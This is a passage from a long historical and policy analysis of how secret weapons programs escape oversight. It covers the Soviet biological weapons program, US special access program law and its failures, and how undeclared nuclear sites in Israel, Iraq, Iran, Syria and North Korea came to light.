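Alibekov defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had outranked Pasechnik in Biopreparat, and much of what outsiders know about the organisation comes from his long debriefing. He also wrote a popular memoir. Leitenberg and Zilinskas checked his claims while writing their history, for which they interviewed about a dozen former program scientists and dozens of others over roughly a decade.

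His account is most reliable on the organisation he helped to run, and later evidence supports his description of it as a huge weapons network behind a civilian front. His claims about events before his time and about the armed forces' plans are less well supported. He wrote that the Red Army used a biological weapon near Stalingrad in 1942 and accidentally infected its own troops, but outside experts have challenged this, and Leitenberg rejects it. He also described work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 intercontinental missile. He had apparently not mentioned the warhead in his debriefings, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody had ever completed or tested such a system.

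These errors fit what Zilinskas says about clearances. A Biopreparat manager could know which institutes existed and what they worked on without seeing the General Staff's war plans. NTI's account of those plans, in which the Soviet Union would have attacked American cities with germs and nuclear weapons together, relies largely on Alibek, so it deserves caution. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whether the intended target was the United States, China or Europe. Their witnesses also came mainly from the civilian side, so their book is better at showing where Alibek was wrong than at showing what the military intended.

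### What remains closed

Most of the missing evidence is in Russia. Three military institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad, have never let in foreign inspectors. The relevant state archives are closed, and it is a crime for a Russian to disclose information about the Soviet program. A few party documents reached the West in the papers of the arms negotiator Vitalii Kataev. None of the officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and the Russian government has returned to the same denial. The CIA has also kept an unknown number of its reports secret, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned more from interviews than from declassified American files.

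In April 2025 the State Department assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of Articles I and II of the convention. It said Russia had absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and was still spending millions of dollars to renovate the institute at Sergiyev Posad. Members of the convention promise to exchange annual reports on their biological research, and the department noted that Russia's have never mentioned its military sites. American and Russian officials held no talks on the subject in 2024.

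The department reached the same conclusion 20 years earlier, citing Russia's refusal to provide information and the influential jobs still held by former weapons officials (Arms Control Today, 2005). The published grounds in both years were mostly secrecy and continuity with the Soviet program, plus construction in 2025, and none of them directly shows that Russia is making a weapon. The classified evidence may be stronger. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012, writing that Russia might be keeping parts of an offensive program but that the situation could also be "better than might be feared".

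An inspection of the three institutes could reduce the uncertainty, but the convention still has no mechanism for one. Its members spent six years negotiating a verification protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Even the annual reports remain voluntary in practice. The Russian International Affairs Council complains in *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* that five of NATO's 32 members failed to submit theirs in 2026, and that Germany missed a year for the first time in four decades. Russia's representative in Geneva had already accused Germany that May of running a military biological program in Ukraine.

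## Special access programs and the classified budget, 1978 to 2026

Most American secret weapons programs are lawful, unlike the Soviet biological program, whose leaders had to hide it from every overseer because it broke a treaty. Congress has passed laws on who must be told about the American programs.

Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the department admits that an acknowledged special access program exists but keeps details such as its technologies and materials secret. It confirms the existence of an unacknowledged program only to people with authorisation. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

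The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy* cites the B-21 bomber as an acknowledged program and the RQ-170 drone, before its disclosure, as an unacknowledged one. Most funding for acknowledged programs appears in the public budget, while the government classifies or disguises the rest. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the Pentagon's special access programs develop or buy technology. The others protect intelligence work and military operations.

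### Yellow Fruit and the law of 1987

Officials restricted secrets in this way for almost twenty years without formal authority. In 1953 President Eisenhower abolished the "restricted" label, which departments had used to keep information from cleared people who did not need it. According to The War Zone, some departments kept restricting information with unofficial "special access" markings. President Nixon gave the practice a legal basis in March 1972, but a congressional committee reported the following year that agencies were still using dozens of unauthorised labels.

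In 1983 an internal audit found large discrepancies in the accounts of Yellow Fruit, an Army program that provided security for covert missions in Central America. Its director, Lieutenant Colonel Dale Duncan, had pretended to retire and open a consulting firm. The firm's offices were a fifteen-minute drive from the Pentagon, but a 1989 Army War College study says nobody in the military leadership had been briefed on it. The War Zone mentions $56,000 receipts for desk calculators. After an FBI investigation, the Army court-martialled Duncan and several others. Nobody fully proved the wider allegations, which included Swiss bank accounts and links to the Iran-Contra affair.

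Captain Lohmann's superiors in the German navy had learned of his film company in much the same way, after someone traced the money. The Pentagon's training course cites Yellow Fruit as a reason for the later controls. The main statute dates from December 1987.

### What Congress must be told

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to report to the defence committees by 1 March each year. The report must give the total requested for special access programs and, for each one, a short description, the main milestones, the cost so far and the estimated total cost. It must also estimate spending for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.

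A second report, due by 1 February, covers new programs. In it, the secretary must justify the special protection and identify any existing program with similar technology or a similar mission, which can help the committees notice duplicate spending across compartments. The secretary must normally give 14 days' notice before declassifying information about a program or changing its classification.

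In 1990 Congress added a waiting period, effective from October 1991, that bars the department from starting a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the committees. The committees cannot veto a program during that time, so to stop one they would have to persuade the department or withhold funding.

A waiver lets the secretary leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. He must decide case by case, and he must still give the missing information, with his reasons, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The other committee members do not receive the program's description and costs, which would let them question the program or cast an informed vote on its funding.

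The statute lists twelve congressional posts whose holders may be told about a waived program, although one person can hold more than one post. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of members at eight, which is correct for the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses but omits the two defence appropriations subcommittees. The Department of Defense also allows access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager for each committee, and it includes the intelligence committees for programs within their jurisdiction.

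The power to waive covers only the contents of the annual reports and the notices of changed classification. On a plain reading, it does not extend to the 30-day notice, so the full committees must be notified before even a waived program starts. The statute does not specify how much that notice must reveal, and the department's access rules suggest that in practice most members learn very little.

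An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists both annual reports, but not the 30-day notice, among the requirements that ended on 31 December 2021. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) still directs officials to prepare annual reviews and reports to meet congressional requirements, so the department evidently has not treated its obligations as over.

Two other laws cover the rest of the government. The first, section 3348 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, dates from November 1993 and applies to civilian departments. It also allows a waiver, but details withheld from the report still go to the oversight committees that would have received it, so the waiver limits their knowledge much less than the Pentagon's version does.

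Congress passed section 3348a in March 2022 to cover programs that the other laws missed. According to the U.S. Code, it applies to any similar sensitive program "established anywhere in the Federal Government", including one set up at the president's direction. Only the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the two party leaders in the Senate receive the reports. But an agency covered by the law may not commit or spend money on such a program until its head has briefed these leaders, and the section has no waiver.

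| Law | Enacted | Programs covered | Who normally receives reports | Who receives waived details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 119 | December 1987 | Department of Defense | Defence committees | Their chairs and senior minority members |
| 50 U.S.C. 3348 | November 1993 | Most other departments | Congressional leaders and the relevant committees | The same leaders and committees |
| 50 U.S.C. 3348a | March 2022 | Programs outside the other reporting laws | Four congressional leaders | No waiver |

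Under the spending ban in section 3348a, Stimson could not have spent two years building plants before he briefed the Speaker. But the ban does not apply to the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons agency or the intelligence agencies, which run most of the programs worth checking. None of the three sections sets a penalty for breaking it.

Members who do have access also get little help from staff. The Department of Defense allows one professional staff member from each party on each committee access to all non-waived programs in that committee's jurisdiction. Members' personal staff get no access.

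The Department of Defense also forbids contractors to give program material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the office that manages the programs. Junkers could not have sent its memorandum to the Reichstag under such a rule. The rule is in some tension with a provision in the U.S. Code that requires secrecy agreements for intelligence contractors to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. A contractor on an intelligence program with special access protection could reasonably wonder which rule to follow.

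### Three secret projects: the F-117, the A-12 and TIMBER WIND

The Air Force decided to develop the F-117, an attack aircraft that was hard to detect by radar, in December 1978. It first flew in June 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). The Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft in November 1988, five years after it became operational, and released a photograph that showed its faceted shape from an oblique angle. Five months later, Aviation Week published its own picture, which revealed the full silhouette and the angle of the wings, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*.

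By then three of the aircraft had crashed, killing two Air Force pilots. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that legal disputes had already made some details public, but also quoted a denial that these had prompted the announcement.

The F-117 was effective in the 1991 Gulf War. An Air Force historian quoted by Edwards Air Force Base recalls pilots dropping bombs down the elevator shaft of an Iraqi communications building. But the public had known about the aircraft for more than two years by then, so its success did not depend on hiding its existence. The earlier secrecy may have delayed work on countermeasures, but that claim is narrower and harder to test.

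The Navy gave its stealth aircraft, the A-12, similar protection with much worse results. In 1988 it hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the plane under a fixed-price contract. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a favourable account of the program in April 1990. Weeks later the contractors told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and would cost more than the price ceiling. A Navy inquiry found that people inside the program had seen signs of serious trouble before Cheney spoke, but had not passed the worst estimates to him.

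Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him what it would cost. He had earlier given Congress a false picture of the program, believing it to be true. The annual report required by section 119 can mislead Congress in the same way, because its cost figures come from the programs' managers. Optimistic managers also mislead their superiors in unclassified programs, but fewer outsiders had the access needed to challenge the A-12's figures.

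The contractors sued, arguing that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that they needed to do the work. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the courts could not decide this claim without exposing state secrets, so neither side could recover money on that part of the dispute. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

The office responsible for President Reagan's missile defence program ran TIMBER WIND, a project to build a rocket powered by a nuclear reactor. The project was unacknowledged until April 1991, when Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, used leaked documents to make it public. The Pentagon's inspector general audited the project in 1992 and concluded that officials had not adequately justified its special access protection.

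That finding matters more than the project's technical merits, which nobody got to test in flight. The inspector general had clearance to examine the reasons for secrecy and found them inadequate, but only after an outsider had exposed the project. The public also had a stake in the project, because a rocket carrying a reactor could fall on people who had no say in the launch.

### The reconnaissance office's money

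The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has built and operated American spy satellites since 1961, but the government did not admit that the office existed until September 1992. In 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, for more than $300 million, and said that they had not known the full cost.

The buildings were in plain view, since the NRO had passed them off as offices for Rockwell, an aerospace company. The NRO said it had given Congress the costs. A joint review by the CIA and the Defense Department found no intention to mislead but criticised the NRO for not showing the project clearly as a single item in its budgets. The senators had therefore approved money for buildings whose total cost they could have found only by adding up the separate items themselves.

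A larger problem emerged in 1995, when newspapers reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent appropriations. By the following year, estimates had risen to nearly $4 billion. The office's satellite programs had kept separate reserves, and the compartments that protected their technology also made it hard for anyone to add up the reserves. In February 1996 the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, removed the NRO's director and deputy director.

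This was a failure of the oversight system created in the 1970s. The committees had clearance, staff and a legal right to the figures, and the office answered to them for its budget every year. Voters had less information, since the government would not confirm that the office existed until 1992, although newspapers had named it in the 1970s.

### The 2013 disclosures

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly". In fact the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including the numbers dialled and the length of the calls but not their content.

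Wyden knew this because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before, and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer. Since 2011 Wyden and Senator Mark Udall had been warning publicly that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, but they could not say what it was.

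The Constitution would probably have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had described the program in a Senate speech, but the Senate could have disciplined him, and he might have lost his access to classified information. He could vote against the program and argue in closed meetings, but he could not tell voters why the public answer was wrong.

The Guardian revealed the program on 5 June 2013 by publishing a secret court order to the telephone company Verizon. Its source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Later that month, Clapper told the Senate committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous", and said he had been thinking of a different program. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the advance notice, although only Clapper could know what he was thinking.

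Defenders of the program pointed out that judges had repeatedly approved it and that the intelligence committees knew about it, so the executive had not concealed it from everyone else. But the judges heard only from the government. Other members of Congress were offered a classified explanation before some votes to renew the law, though in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not circulate it to the rest of the House. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised collection on this scale, and Congress ended the bulk program that year.

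In August 2013 the Washington Post published details of the intelligence budget from another of Snowden's documents. The request for fiscal year 2013 totaled $52.6 billion. The government was already publishing totals, but the document also revealed how the money was divided among agencies, with $14.7 billion for the CIA, and what they wanted to do with it.

### The published total

In 1976, the Church Committee recommended publishing the total intelligence budget. The government first published a total in October 1997, after the Federation of American Scientists sued. The total was $26.6 billion for that year. The government disclosed $26.7 billion for 1998 and then stopped publishing the figure.

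Regular disclosure began only after Congress required it in 2007. That year's figure of $43.5 billion covered the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and other work for the government as a whole. It left out the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces, so it is not directly comparable with the totals from the 1990s. The government has published a separate military figure since fiscal 2010. For fiscal 2024 it reported $76.5 billion for the national program and $29.8 billion for the military program, a total of $106.3 billion.

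James Schlesinger's fear that Congress would cut a published total has not come true. Publication is also not known to have caused any intelligence loss, though an adversary would have little reason to announce one. But voters cannot tell from the totals whether the money went to satellites, spies or computers. The totals also leave out most special access weapons programs, which belong to the wider defence budget, so they would not have included the F-117.

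### Are there programs that nobody reports?

In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had a long-running program to recover and study crashed craft of non-human origin. He said that officials had refused him access and that the program escaped congressional oversight, partly by using money meant for other purposes. Most of his account came from other people, whom he did not name in public.

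The allegation contains two claims. The first, that the government has craft no human built, would need extraordinary proof. The second is that some classified program has avoided all its lawful overseers. This is possible even if the first claim is false, because Yellow Fruit had escaped oversight by the Army's leaders.

The Pentagon opened its All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates unidentified objects, in 2022 to meet a requirement in that year's defence act (DefenseScoop, 2025). In a historical report published in March 2024, the office's investigators found no evidence that the government had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. They traced some stories of such technology to real secret programs that witnesses had misunderstood. They also found that believers in these stories had proposed a program called KONA BLUE to the Department of Homeland Security, which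 rejected it.

The report is better evidence than Grusch's testimony because its investigators could compare specific claims with classified records. Still, the office belongs to the department accused of hiding the program, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the records. MeriTalk reports that lawmakers were dissatisfied with the quantity and transparency of the office's reports, and that the defence act for fiscal 2026 expanded the office's briefings to Congress. Christopher Mellon, a former Pentagon intelligence official who campaigns for disclosure, had publicly promoted two of the measures that lawmakers adopted. The lawmakers' dissatisfaction is not evidence that the craft exist.

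The 2022 law on programs outside the other reporting rules does not settle the matter either. Congress plainly thought a program could escape those rules, but it could have closed the gap without knowing of any that had.

Useful evidence would start with a detail that investigators can look up, such as a program name, contract, building or manager's name. The Department of Defense keeps a central list of people with access to its special access programs and of approved facilities, along with records of the program information it gives to Congress. Cleared investigators from outside the department could compare these records. A program with staff and a facility but no matching notice to Congress would be strong evidence of a breach, once investigators had ruled out a waiver known only to the committee leaders.

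A completely hidden program would be missing from all the lists, so the investigators would also need to trace the money. They could compare a contractor's secure buildings, payroll and invoices with the programs that the government admits, in closed session, to funding. Unexplained payments would support the second claim, as they did in 1983. The first claim would require physical material that independent laboratories could test, with a record of where it came from and who had held it.

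A search that found nothing would make a large program of this kind much less likely, but it could not prove that none exists. A project that employed hundreds of people for decades would have to pay wages, occupy buildings and replace staff who retired, leaving more records each year. A search could still miss a small operation that lasted a few months and used a cover company and a cooperative paymaster.

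## Undeclared nuclear sites and who found them, 1958 to 2026

Investigators looking for an unreported American program could start from the Pentagon's own lists. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, also start from governments' lists of their nuclear sites, and until the 1990s they rarely looked anywhere else. People outside the agency usually found the sites that governments had left off.

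A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for power stations, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a separate chemical plant extracts it from the used fuel.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government declares its stocks and facilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations by weighing and sampling material, and use seals and cameras between visits. These checks are good at detecting a shortage in declared stocks but poor at finding a plant that was never declared. The standard agreement of the early 1970s limited routine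 inspections to agreed points in declared facilities, partly because West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their commercial secrets. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it rarely did, and a government could refuse.

### Dimona

Israel never joined the treaty, so it owed the agency no general declaration. It hid its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, mainly from the United States. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the project to a secret 1955 decision to explore making nuclear explosives. In October 1957 France agreed to supply a large reactor that could produce plutonium. If Washington had known, it would probably have pressed France to cancel the deal or insist on safeguards.

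American officials missed several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that the country planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small one that an American company was openly building at Soreq. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American counterpart that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, which some reactors need. A memorandum of that conversation did not get past the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission until December 1960.

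American U-2 aircraft may have photographed the site by then. Dino Brugioni, a former CIA photo interpreter, later said that pictures from 1958 showed the excavation and that President Eisenhower, when briefed, asked for no follow-up. Cohen and Burr leave open how much the photographs revealed, who saw them, and whether Eisenhower chose to ignore the evidence. More than a hundred American documents from 1960 and 1961 were still classified when they wrote.

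Washington finally followed up on a tip that came in late July 1960 from an employee of the company building the Soreq reactor. An Israeli oil executive had told him that French workers were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba. In September the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury official, said it was a textile plant. At 87, Cohen told the historians he had made this up on the spot, though in December 1960 he had called it "our story at the time".

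Military attachés then photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was plainly visible. On 8 December an American intelligence estimate concluded that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. Thirteen days later Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion gave the Knesset, Israel's parliament, a less accurate account, saying that the reactor was exclusively peaceful.

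American scientists visited Israel's Dimona nuclear site eight times between 1961 and 1969. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid an underground plant for separating plutonium and presented the site as a training centre for civilian nuclear work. In 1965 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol tried to postpone a visit until after the November elections, which could have left the site unvisited for nearly two years (Jewish Virtual Library). The visits ended after President Nixon agreed to accept Israel's nuclear status as long as it stayed secret.

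The public got detailed evidence of Israel's nuclear weapons program in October 1986, when the Sunday Times published photographs by Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician. Experts the newspaper consulted estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. Israeli agents had abducted Vanunu in Rome before the photographs appeared, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. At the time of publication, the US government had known the Dimona reactor's likely purpose for nearly 26 years. The IAEA has never inspected the reactor.

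### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists began a secret enrichment program. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while some of the secret work went on in other buildings there. Iraq was also building a much larger plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, the method Ernest Lawrence had developed for the Manhattan Project. Western analysts considered the method obsolete and were not looking for it.

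Iraq's program came to light after the country lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to undeclared sites, and an Iraqi defector described the equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the program in July, about nine years after starting it. The CIA (2003) acknowledged that the discovery had surprised both the IAEA and American intelligence.

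South Africa's government presented its enrichment plant as a civilian project but used it to make material for six bombs. The first strong evidence of a weapons program came in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western pressure helped stop the test. Outsiders remained suspicious, but none produced proof of a finished bomb.

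F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material without mentioning what some of it had been used for. Inspectors worked in the country for more than a year before de Klerk first told parliament, on 24 March 1993, that the government had built the bombs and destroyed them. The inspectors could then compare the enrichment plant's operating records with the remaining uranium, and they found no sign that any was missing.

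### Swabs and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that inspectors could check all declared nuclear material and still miss a weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded partly by looking for traces of undeclared nuclear work as well as for missing material. Inspectors wipe surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories measure the mix of isotopes in individual particles from the cloths. Nuclear plants shed these particles, which are very hard to clean away completely.

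Laboratory analysis of samples taken at a declared site in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. The agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused.

In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that governments can accept in addition to ordinary safeguards. It requires them to report uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, some research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually demand access at 24 hours' notice and may take samples at undeclared places to resolve a question. More than 140 states have the protocol in force. It makes a hidden program harder to run, but inspectors have no general right to search a country and still need a reason to choose a place.

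### Who found Natanz?

In the best-known case, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, got most of the credit for revealing two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, named them at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*).

Jafarzadeh said builders had been working at Natanz for two years under cover of a project to stop the desert spreading. He named a front company, Kala-Electric, and its director. He said the local governor's office had quarrelled with the atomic energy organisation because nobody would tell it what the site was for, and that a deputy governor of the province had been refused entry. He also said the organisation was building a heavy water plant at Arak, and that the state planning and budget office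 did not oversee the plant's spending. If he was right, information about the sites was withheld from both the IAEA and Iranian officials with a claim to it.

Jafarzadeh's posted statement correctly described Arak as a heavy water project but never mentioned enrichment or centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines Iran planned to install at Natanz. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) notes that Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, publicly identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant that December. The rest of the statement covered subjects from nerve gas to the hiring of Russian scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* says only that some of the information from Jafarzadeh's group later proved accurate.

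American intelligence had almost certainly found Natanz first. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis sets out the evidence in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Mark Hibbs, a nuclear journalist, had reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite photographs and Iran's purchases. He also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months before his article, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, confirmed the timing. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) puts the reported briefing nearly three months before the press conference. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, which gives this account extra weight.

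The CIA director's account is less useful than Hibbs's article, which he published in 2002, before officials had a stake in this dispute. Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, called it "flat wrong" to say that the Iranian opposition's reports had surprised his agency. But he was defending its record, and he referred to reports from "last year", which taken literally means 2003. David Kay, who had led the CIA's search for weapons in Iraq, had claimed that the agency was surprised and did not withdraw the claim (Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*).

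It is harder to establish whether an intelligence service gave the exiles the information. Lewis believes that somebody leaked it to them and they garbled it. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, told the New Yorker in 2006 that a friendly government had offered the information to more than one opposition group. Ahy belonged to a rival camp and had little reason to give the council credit. The council's disclosure came a few weeks after the American briefing, which is consistent with a leak.

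The omission of centrifuges fits a leak less well than Lewis suggests. An intelligence service that thought Natanz was an enrichment plant could have told the exiles so. A builder or provincial official, however, might know about the excavation and the quarrel without knowing what the site was for. The group may also have received the location from abroad and added details from its own contacts. No public document establishes where it got its information.

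The press conference still helped the IAEA, which already had the coordinates and was studying commercial satellite photographs but needed Iran's permission to enter. Public attention made it harder for Iran to delay, and it declared both sites in February 2003 and let inspectors into Natanz that month. Building Natanz had not in itself broken the rules, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

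The exiles had come close to finding the proven breach. They had named a company, Kala-Electric (usually written Kalaye Electric), and Iran had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at its workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed sampling there until August 2003. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted the tests. The agency's board still took more than two years to find Iran in non-compliance, although it had routinely reported the earlier violations by Iraq, Romania and North Korea. Gerami and Goldschmidt link the delay to political divisions over the war in Iraq.

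### Al Kibar, Fordow and Yongbyon

Syria never declared its reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its builders hid the reactor's shape behind plain outer walls, and Syria later said it was an ordinary military building. American analysts noticed the building in satellite photographs in 2005 but could not tell what it was. Photographs from inside, obtained in the spring of 2007, convinced American and Israeli officials that it was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help.

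Israel bombed the undeclared site in Syria on 6 September 2007. The United States told the IAEA and the public only the following April, about seven years after construction had probably begun. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Its inspectors could no longer examine that building because the governments that knew about it told the agency only after the bombing.

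Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain on a military site near Qom, while inspectors were regularly visiting its first, at Natanz. Western intelligence services had been watching Fordow for several years before Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in a short letter on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had realised the services knew. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery. Iran maintained that the 180-day rule still applied, but in 2003 it had accepted a stricter rule that requires a government to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. The agency said Iran could not withdraw from that rule on its own.

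North Korea itself revealed its enrichment site at Yongbyon. American officials had accused the country in 2002 of pursuing enrichment, and Tenet counted the evidence behind that charge as an intelligence success, but the officials could not show where the centrifuges were. Satellites had photographed the outside of a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex many times before North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, inside on 12 November 2010 and showed him what they said were 2,000 centrifuges.

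Hecker's guides said work on the hall had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. He doubted that anybody could have mastered the technology in 19 months. North Korea had probably developed it at another site, which it did not show him.

### How enrichment plants shrank

An enrichment hall could go unnoticed inside an existing building because the technology had changed. K-25, the Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, had two wings, each about half a mile long, and roughly 490,000 square metres of floor. The Army built a power station of about 238 megawatts beside it. Outside analysts used satellite photographs to measure the hall at Yongbyon, which was about 120 metres long and 15 wide. Its area of about 1,800 square metres was less than half of 1 per cent of K-25's floor area.

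Much of that difference is due to output, since K-25 was built to produce far more. Electricity use per unit of enrichment work is a fairer comparison. Diffusion plants used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit, while modern centrifuges need about 50. Enrichment work that takes 10 megawatts by diffusion takes about 0.2 megawatts with modern centrifuges, though older designs use more. Diffusion also needs thousands of successive stages because each one enriches the uranium only slightly, so even a low-output plant has to be large. A government can start with a few hundred centrifuges and add more.

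This weakened detection methods that had worked for decades, such as looking for new power lines and giant roofs. Digging could still reveal a site, as it did at Natanz, and so could purchases of specialised parts. American analysts therefore combined photographs with procurement records. AI data centres, by contrast, have so far grown larger as their technology improved.

### Two false alarms

The same search for excavations and suspicious purchases also misled analysts. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, where thousands of people were digging. Officials feared it would hold a reactor and a plutonium plant, in breach of a 1994 agreement freezing North Korea's plutonium program. North Korea denied this and demanded money for a visit. It let a team in after months of talks, alongside American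 food aid.

In May 1999 the Americans found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and were poorly suited to house either. A second visit a year later found no significant change. North Korea might have removed equipment during the negotiations, but it could not easily have changed the layout of the tunnels, so the finding was persuasive. The analysts were right to suspect the government, but its real enrichment program was getting under way elsewhere in these years.

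The United States went to war in Iraq before the search was finished. The American intelligence community judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It said Iraq had no nuclear weapon and probably could not make one until 2007 to 2009, but most agencies believed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Part of the evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for centrifuges and others thought were for ordinary rockets.

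IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In February 2004 Tenet admitted that the searchers had not found the expected chemical or biological weapons and that "we may have overestimated" Iraq's nuclear progress. He called these conclusions provisional. That autumn, American investigators concluded in their final report that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not restarted it.

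Tenet defended the mistaken estimate by noting that Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and could not account for weapons it had once possessed. He argued that concluding Iraq had destroyed them would have meant ignoring what the United Nations could not verify. But Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal secretly and kept poor records, so the missing paperwork did not show that the weapons survived. Some of the supporting evidence was also false, and analysts had overlooked a notice that one source had fabricated information. Tenet asked whether his analysts had overestimated Iraq's progress in 2002 because they had missed it before 1991. They probably had, since he listed the earlier mistake among the reasons for the judgment.

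The inspectors in Iraq were right about its nuclear program in 2003, but this does not show that inspection is always more reliable than intelligence, because they had unusually strong powers under Security Council resolutions. In the 1980s, without those powers, their agency missed the nuclear program Iraq was running.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

By 2026 inspectors had also lost track of nuclear material in Iran that they had already counted. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared places, according to the text in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The same day Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant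 the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. They have never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stores enriched uranium, but nobody has confirmed its location.

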